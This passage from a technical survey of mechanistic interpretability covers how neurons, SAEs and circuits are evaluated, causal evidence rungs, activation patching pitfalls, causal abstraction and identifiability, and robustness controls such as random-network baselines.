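Researchers were interested in neurons before they were interested in dictionaries. Barez and colleagues describe early studies of recurrent networks in which researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets. Results from transformers were less encouraging. In 2023, raters at Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median score was 0. Researchers at OpenAI found that same year that only about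 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by their most generous measure. After these results, many researchers turned to SAEs.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review). In another well-known example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata found that no later neuron read that combination.

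In the main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed since its release, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the original network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after retraining. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If superposition explained why neurons were hard to interpret, each neuron in these networks should have represented more unrelated concepts instead. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, although people may disagree about which neurons are "interpretable".

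Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Separating them can make a large difference. In the two-neuron example, neuron 2 responds to both French and legal text, but each of its poles has only one job. About 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

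In this account, much of the apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that gradually extend an existing role. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that its roles were unrelated.

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Such a model divides its MLP layers into groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. Most neurons had one causal role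 or one that greatly outweighed the others, though some were polysemantic.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. A description that achieves this captures much of what the neuron does when it is strongly active, but less about its weak activations.

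In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also support the case for neurons, by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The number of functions a researcher assigns to a neuron can therefore depend on whether they label its inputs or its output.

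Researchers were already using neurons for circuit tracing before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (November 2025), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a basis as SAEs. They claimed less than Cammarata, accepting that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons and arguing only that some neuron-based descriptions are interpretable. A researcher can therefore build circuits from neurons without believing that the whole network is clean.

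*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) makes the most detailed objection. It credits that earlier work and measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in prediction error as Goodfire. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a person could not read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction.

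inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. It needs 12% if the researcher ranks all the neurons together. Some of the apparent cleanness may come from the router as well. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm grouped the tokens in place of the router, so part of their selectivity came from the sorting of the tokens. These results challenge the claim about sparsity more than the claim about meaning. The 90% figure still needs an independent test, and inneratom-ai plans one.

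Other researchers doubt that the results change much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This may be the most important gap, because describing each neuron does not explain what thousands of them compute together.

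Both sides could be partly right about superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, MLP neurons can be clean even though the residual stream still has to be analyzed using directions. The sentiment direction is in the residual stream, so the Goodfire results do not make it obsolete.

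The best unit also depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Researchers who want to avoid training a second network therefore have good reason to start with MLP neurons, though they will probably still want a learned direction if they need the most accurate detector.

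### Recording granularity as three entries

A useful record has separate entries for the unit, the range and the level.

1. **Unit.** Name the type of unit, its location and how many the explanation uses. Say whether the unit is a causal bottleneck and whether it belongs to the model. For a learned unit, add the settings that affect its size, such as the number of entries in an SAE's dictionary. For a neuron, say which pole and what strength of activation the description covers. For a circuit, name the type of node.
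2. **Range.** Describe the inputs used to find the unit and the inputs used to test it. "Language" is too vague if all the texts were film reviews. Say whether the result concerns individual prompts or an average.
3. **Level.** Say whether the explanation identifies physical parts, describes the steps of an algorithm or only names the task. If it connects two levels, record both and the evidence for the connection.

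Here is how the entries might look for four results:

| Result | Unit | Range | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie circuit in GPT-2 small | Nine attention heads, part of the model | Templated movie prompts | Physical parts and algorithm |
| Sentiment ablation in Pythia-2.8b | A sentiment direction at every token and layer, found from data | Average over film reviews that the model had classified correctly | Algorithm: the model uses a sentiment variable |
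| DAS in Pythia-1.4b | One direction, trained on pairs of inputs | Template and real reviews, reported separately | Algorithm: the direction acts as the sentiment variable |
| Neuron descriptions by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues | One MLP neuron, part of the model, mainly at strong activations | General text | Physical part and its function |

Separate entries make it easier to see whether a comparison is fair. In the 2023 sentiment study, patching the movie circuit flipped far more predictions than patching the sentiment direction alone. The model, prompts and positions were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of unit. Comparing either result with the DAS result on real reviews would be much less informative, because the model and the range of inputs also differ.

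## How to rate the strength of a method's causal evidence

A rating of causal evidence should record both its kind (the causal rung) and its size (the causal influence), because neither predicts the other well. Khan and colleagues found a strong association between emotion directions and sentiment, but when they moved up a rung by removing the directions, they found weak influence.

### Pearl's three rungs

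The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder of three rungs, each needing stronger evidence than the one below. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the ladder applies to sentiment in the same way. Let $h$ be a review's activation along the sentiment direction and $y$ the model's verdict, positive or negative.

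An **association** means that knowing $h$ helps to predict $y$:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y).$$

For an **intervention**, the experimenter sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$, lets the rest of the network run, and checks whether the verdicts change:

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y).$$

A **counterfactual** concerns a single run. The model has read review $x_0$, produced activation $h_0$ and given verdict $y_0$. The question is whether it would have given a different verdict if the activation had been $\tilde h$:

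$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) \neq y_0.$$

A representation can predict a model's output without influencing it. Suppose a model encodes a review's sentiment as +1 or −1 in two places, but later layers use only one of them. Half the reviews are positive, and the model classifies them all correctly. If $h$ is the unused copy, then $p(\text{positive} \mid h = +1) = 1$, so a probe trained on it would predict the output perfectly. But $p(\text{positive} \mid do(h := +1)) = 0.5$, the same as without the intervention. The unused copy and the output are correlated only because the review's text determines both.

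Pearl's method answers a counterfactual question in three steps: infer from the observed run everything else that led to the verdict, change $h$, and run the model forward with everything else held as it was. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching makes the change but lacks a structural model, meaning an account of what should stay fixed. This seems too strict for a single activation. Researchers have the network's weights, and with any randomness switched off the same review always gets the same verdict, so they can rerun it with one activation changed and see the result. A concept is much harder, because nobody knows exactly which activations would differ if the model had taken this review to be negative, and therefore which ones to change and which to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

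### What each method supports

The table follows Joshi and colleagues in placing the main methods on the ladder, and applies each to the sentiment direction.

| Method | Rung | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Association | Sentiment can be read from these activations | Whether the model uses it |
| SAE | Association | One dictionary entry tends to be active on praise | Whether another dictionary would fit equally well, and whether the model uses the entry |
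| Activation patching, ablation | Intervention | Changing this direction changes verdicts on the tested reviews | Whether other parts could do the same job |
| Steering | Intervention | Adding the direction makes the output more positive or negative | Whether the model's own judgments run through the direction |
| DAS | Intervention | Swapping values along the direction changes verdicts as a change of sentiment would | Whether a different direction or algorithm would fit equally well |

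None of these methods reaches the third rung. DAS comes closest, because it compares the model's answer with the answer a hypothesis predicts for the same pair of inputs. But its result is an average over many pairs, so Joshi and colleagues count it as interventional. They reserve the third rung for tests such as causal scrubbing, in which a researcher replaces every activation that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis and checks that the model's behaviour stays the same.

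Steering results need particular care because they show that a vector can control the model's output without showing that the model normally uses that vector to judge reviews. The vector may combine several concepts, or it may push the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. The output changes in either case.

The sentiment study shows that a good result on one rung is a poor guide to the next. The method that best identified sentiment was not the best at changing a model's output. Tigges and colleagues took words from ordinary web text with extreme scores along each direction in GPT-2 small, and had GPT-4 label them as positive or negative. The direction from a trained probe agreed with the labels most often, 89% of the time, against 86% for DAS and 78 to 81% for the other three methods. But in Pythia-1.4b, swapping values along the probe's direction flipped only 16.8% of the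 model's predictions on real reviews, slightly fewer than the mean difference and less than a third as many as DAS. The two tests used different models, and Tigges and colleagues had trained DAS specifically to change outputs, so some advantage for DAS in the second test was to be expected.

### How one component can score 0% or 100%

Patching can run in two directions, and the result can depend on which one is used. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these noising and denoising. In noising, researchers run the model on a clean input, such as a positive review, and insert an activation from a run on a corrupted input, such as the same review with negative words. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted input and insert an activation from the clean run.

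Suppose a model has two components, A and B, that switch on when they detect praise. One version of the model outputs "great" if either component is on, and another outputs "great" only if both are on. Otherwise, both versions output "terrible".

| Run | A | B | Output with "A or B" | Output with "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | On | On | Great | Great |
| Corrupted | Off | Off | Terrible | Terrible |
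| Noising A | Off | On | Great | Terrible |
| Denoising A | On | Off | Great | Terrible |

If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, noising A destroys 0% of it and denoising A restores 100%. If the behaviour needs both, noising A destroys 100% of it and denoising A restores 0%. If A and B each contribute half of the output score, both experiments give 50%. A reported influence of 0% for A therefore means very little unless the researcher also says whether they noised or denoised A.

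Real networks contain approximate versions of both cases. An "and" can arise when a later attention head depends on an earlier one. An "or" can arise from backup heads, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. The measured effect of disabling the original head was therefore only about 30% of its normal contribution, though this was still large enough for the head to look important.

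Redundancy also affects automated searches for circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that starts from the corrupted run and restores components one at a time. If the behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A changes nothing, so the search marks A as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings the behaviour back, so the search keeps only B. In the opposite order, it would keep only A. A noising search finds both. By the same reasoning, a noising search would keep only one of two components when either is enough to produce the behaviour.

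Denoising can also miss earlier components that the model needs, because restoring a late component can restore their effects too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising the neuron fully restores the answer because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's contribution. Noising the head shows that the model needs it as well.

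### Sufficient, necessary or unique

A component is sufficient if restoring it restores the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. When either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient but not necessary, whereas when the behaviour requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* likewise links denoising to sufficiency and noising to necessity.

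The sufficiency score of Barez and colleagues is stricter than denoising because it replaces everything except the chosen part, while denoising lets later components respond to the restored activation. For example, head 8.5 in the movie circuit might restore the verdict partly through later layers. Denoising would count that effect, but a test that also replaced those layers would not.

Researchers disagree about what it takes to show necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda accept noising as a test. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both tests but treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about whether a particular input would have produced a different output without the component. An average result can obscure which inputs depended on the component. After Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b, the model still classified 62% of the reviews correctly. It would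 therefore be accurate to call the direction necessary on 38% of these reviews under this ablation, but too strong to call it necessary for sentiment classification.

Uniqueness means that no other part or explanation would pass the same tests. Neither noising nor denoising can establish uniqueness, because each tests only the candidate the researcher chose. Circuits are also rarely minimal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually test whether a set of components is sufficient without claiming it is the smallest such set. The whole model is always sufficient, so a high sufficiency score is informative only if the circuit excludes much of the model.

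### What the replacement value tests

Ablation and patching replace an activation with different values. Suppose a head writes the number 8 on positive reviews and 2 on negative ones, and the logit for "great" minus the logit for "terrible" equals that number minus 5. On a positive review, the difference is 3. The replacements in the table give quite different effects for this head.

| Replacement | New value | New gap | Effect | Question |
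|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 8 | What if the head contributed nothing? |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 3 | What if the head gave only its average contribution? |
| Value from a negative review | 2 | −3 | 6 | What if the head carried the opposite sentiment? |
| Value from a random review | 8 or 2 | 3 or −3 | 0 or 6 | What if the head carried another review's sentiment? |

Zero ablation has the largest effect here, but only because 0 is further from normal than any value the head produces. The mean, 5, is also unnatural because no review produces it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, reports the objection that both kinds of ablation can take the model too far from activations that could actually occur. Resampling, which replaces an activation with its value on another input, reduces this problem.

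Resampling also lets the experimenter choose which feature of a prompt to test. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model process the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows which parts process the language. Patching does not reveal the parts that process what the two prompts share. For example, patching between a positive and a negative film review can find the heads that carry sentiment, but it will probably miss any that recognise the text as a film review.

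A useful rating of causal influence includes the direction of the patch, the replacement, the positions in the text, the prompts, the output measure and the effect of a random baseline. The choice of positions can make a large difference. In the Pythia-2.8b ablation, Tigges and colleagues attribute nearly half of the lost accuracy to the comma positions alone.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Many claims in interpretability concern an algorithm as well as a part, for example that a model first works out the sentiment of a review and then chooses a word to match. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the basic condition as

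$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into a state of the algorithm. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change to the algorithm.

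Their main example is a same-or-different task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes whether the left pair matches ($B_1$) and whether the right pair matches ($B_2$), then checks whether the two values agree.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network works this way. It uses a base input in which the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "no", and a source input in which the right pair matches. The intervention copies the activations of the part of the network that supposedly holds $B_2$ from the source run into the base run. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This is activation patching with a specific prediction,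 and DAS uses it to search for the part of the network that holds a variable such as $B_2$.

In a network trained on this task, researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for $B_1$ and $B_2$. They could separate the two after rotating the activation space, that is, describing the same activations along new axes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version of the theory, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own non-overlapping block of the network's variables.

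The general theory permits much stranger changes of description than a rotation. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that stores whether the left pair matches ($D_1$) and the final answer ($D_2$). It doesn't store whether the right pair matches ($B_2$), but this can be worked out, since the right pair matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0. To act as if only the left pair had changed, an experimenter sets $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to 1. With the right combination of changes, this circuit behaves just like one that computes $B_1$ and $B_2$ separately, but it is far from obvious that the two implement the same algorithm.

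### When the map is too flexible

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. If researchers may use any invertible map to redescribe each layer, they can match almost any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

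If an activation identifies the input, it contains everything needed to compute any function of that input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's output after a swap and choose an activation that makes the network produce that output, in which case the map is performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On the same-or-different task, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps located $B_1$ and $B_2$ less accurately in the third layer of a small network than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer seemed to show where $B_1$ and $B_2$ were located. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Non-linear maps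 matched an algorithm for this task to models too small to have learned it, and reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when there is independent reason to think the feature is linear. In the largest model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's ability during training much more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did. But they could not justify the restriction in general, and they cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues answered that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, though there were examples in smaller networks. Without the restriction, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do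 that. Probing has the same problem, since a complex enough probe can memorise its labels.

In a different reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a contrived map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map allows control over the network. But they deny that every such map gives a good explanation. People usually want to know how a system will behave on new inputs or after more training, and they can't learn that from a map tailored to one set of inputs. If a network really compares pairs, a map found with shapes and faces should still work with arrows.

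The two papers agree more than their framing suggests. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the contrived maps were hard to learn, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms tested on the same-or-different task. Testing maps on new kinds of input is therefore a better safeguard than relying on bad maps being hard to learn. The sentiment direction does reasonably well by this standard. It is linear, and the DAS direction trained on a few template reviews flipped more than half of the verdicts on real reviews, while a random direction flipped 0.6%.

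### Many explanations for one behaviour

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit.

Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving 45,543 interpretations in total. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

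As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this experiment had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation could not single out one candidate either.

The networks were tiny, and two explanations counted as incompatible even if they described the same algorithm in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

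The underlying issue is identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation, up to differences that do not matter. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. Suppose every available text either praises a film or complains about a hotel. Analyzing those texts alone could not separate a sentiment direction from a topic direction. Separating them would require more varied data, such as complaints about films, or an assumption strong enough to rule out one of the options.

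How much identification a researcher needs depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the right subspace, even if the individual directions within it remain ambiguous. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires identifying the individual directions. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that every purpose needs a unique explanation. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

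### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often interpretability papers describe their results in language that suggests a higher rung than their methods reach. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated each claim's method and wording separately. For wording, "predicts" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" as the third rung. A claim had a gap if its wording ranked above its method.

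Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most gaps were one rung, typically a patching result described in the language of mechanisms. About one claim in eight had a two-rung gap, such as a probe result reported as "the model encodes X". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. Without the 12 gaps that rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47.0%.

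Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and rated the claims under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then rated them again from fixed instructions. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method's rung, above the preset threshold of 0.6, but only 0.56 for the wording. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across models. Opus found a gap in 41.9% of claims under the fixed instructions, well below its original figure. The models may agree partly because they share training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are correct.

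The result also depends on what the verbs mean. The raters' instructions treat "encodes" as a third-rung word, but a checklist at the end of the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A paper that used "encodes" to describe a probe result would therefore overstate its evidence by two rungs under the instructions, but not at all under the checklist. The checklist also lists interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, although the instructions put them on the second rung. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the field lacks a common vocabulary than of any precise rate of overstatement. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy.

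The sentiment study's abstract says that models represent sentiment linearly, a claim that would rank one rung above the study's patching evidence under the raters' instructions. Geiger and colleagues propose a more specific test, in which an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Probes address the first condition and patching addresses the second. To address the third, a researcher could look for sarcastic reviews that score as positive along the sentiment direction and check whether that score causes the model to misjudge them.

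### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers think the focus on causal identification is misplaced. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should measure progress by results on well-chosen proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal that is harder to test. For instance, if a method helps to catch harmful behaviour, it matters less whether it has found the model's true variables. This argument is strong, because a method can score very well on metrics such as an SAE's reconstruction error but reveal little about how a model works.

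Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if whatever produced it also holds outside the proxy. Several internal explanations may account equally well for a good score but predict different results on new data. They mention probes built on SAE features, which worked in training but failed when the inputs changed. In their view, asking what the evidence identifies would have made that failure predictable.

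That last claim is the weakest part of the reply. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts failures in advance, and a pragmatist could fairly say that it is easier to find failures by trying a probe on new data. Good performance is probably enough for a detector that will only see inputs like those in its tests. The case for causal evidence is much stronger when a developer wants to remove a behaviour, or has to rely on a method in situations that no available test covers.

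## How to test whether a method's results are robust

Many changes that leave a model's weights alone can still alter a method's results. A method can survive one such change but not another, so it helps to test them separately:

1. **New samples:** repeat the analysis on other texts from the same source.
2. **New seeds:** retrain a probe or SAE from different random starting values.
3. **Changed settings:** use another prompt format, replacement value or way of combining results across prompts.
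4. **Shifted inputs:** test the result on a different kind of text, such as hotel reviews in place of film reviews.
5. **Misleading inputs:** look for texts that make the method give a wrong answer.

Some tests do not apply to some methods. For example, finding a sentiment direction by averaging activations involves no random initialization, so it cannot be tested by changing the seed.

Steering vectors show how much results can differ from test to test. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each one, they computed a mean-difference vector from answers that did and did not show the behaviour, then added the vector to the residual stream. They measured how much this changed the logit difference between the two possible answers to a multiple-choice question.

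The vectors varied widely from sample to sample with 5 to 30 training examples, and were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.99) with 200 to 500. But changing the format of the training prompts, for instance by adding an instruction, often produced a very different vector. Across seven formats, the similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors from all seven formats still moved answers in the intended direction on average, and no format was clearly best.

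The average hid the fact that steering moved about a third of test questions the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. If steering changes the gap by +3, +2 and −1 on three questions, for example, the average is +1.3 even though one answer got worse. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports that about half the samples moved the wrong way for the six least steerable behaviours. Braun and colleagues could partly predict these failures, because steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions.

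### Running the method on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations for networks that have learned nothing.

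The simplest check is to replace a model's weights with random numbers, keep its architecture, and run the whole method again. Repeating this with $B$ random networks gives a p-value:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B + 1},$$

where $T$ is the method's score on the trained network. If 20 random networks all score below $T$, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of them reach it, the p-value is 3/21, or 0.14.

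*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to sentiment probes in BERT, an older Google language model. The probes used activations averaged over each of 1,000 film-review sentences. They did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model. But they were not significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

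A probe can detect sentiment even in a random network because the network gives each word its own vector, and the average of those vectors still reflects which words a sentence contains. The probe can then learn that "wonderful" goes with praise. The probe's accuracy on BERT is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned a representation of sentiment, though it may still have one.

The results of this control also depend on which parts of the model are randomised. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them separates what those layers add from what the word vectors already contain. In a test of this version on Pythia-160M, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places accounted for about 45% of the variation using the word vectors alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random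 layers, and the difference was significant by the end of the network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in three ways: redrawing every weight, redrawing everything except the word vectors, and restoring the weights from before training. They also gave the trained model pure noise in place of word vectors, a case in which there should be nothing to find.

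For each SAE, a language model described 100 entries based on the texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for noise were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

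A good description score therefore does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned. In random networks, entries in both early and late layers mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas in trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range. An entry that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe accurately, but it reveals little about what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring both how well the descriptions fit and how abstract the entries are.

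Random networks are a less useful control for ablation. An untrained network cannot classify reviews, so ablating its "sentiment direction" cannot remove that ability. A better comparison is to ablate random directions in the trained model, as Tigges and colleagues did. Causal methods can still fail the random-network control. For example, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps matched an algorithm to untrained models with perfect accuracy.

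### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Passing this control is a low bar, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to propose that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

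$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions and $D$ is the score for a wrong answer. For the movie circuit, the questions could be what the model predicts on various prompts, the candidates could be sets of attention heads, and $D$ could be the difference in the gap between "great" and "terrible". Researchers only ever test some of the possible prompts, so the circuit with the lowest measured error is an estimate and needs a measure of uncertainty, just as a poll does.

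The proposal distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail. The estimate may vary from sample to sample. Every candidate explanation may fit badly. Several incompatible candidates may fit equally well, a lack of identifiability that more data will not fix. Finally, the researcher may have measured something other than what they claim, for example by reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model computes sentiment. Resampling can reveal the first failure, and tests on random networks can often reveal the last.

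The proposal does not require every paper to use this notation. It also exempts exploratory work, since researchers looking for hypotheses have nothing to test yet.

### Circuits under new samples and settings

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) drew attention to how test settings affect circuit results. Testing a circuit requires at least six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same settings.

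Miller and colleagues then retested several published circuits. The best known, in GPT-2 small, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to choices like this one, so a score partly reflects how the researcher ran the test.

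Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) later examined whether the circuit itself changes, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the separate effects of patching each connection, or edge, all at once. It uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the "John and Mary" task, making a verb agree with its subject, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

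To simulate new samples, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and found a circuit for each. This procedure is called bootstrapping. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index:

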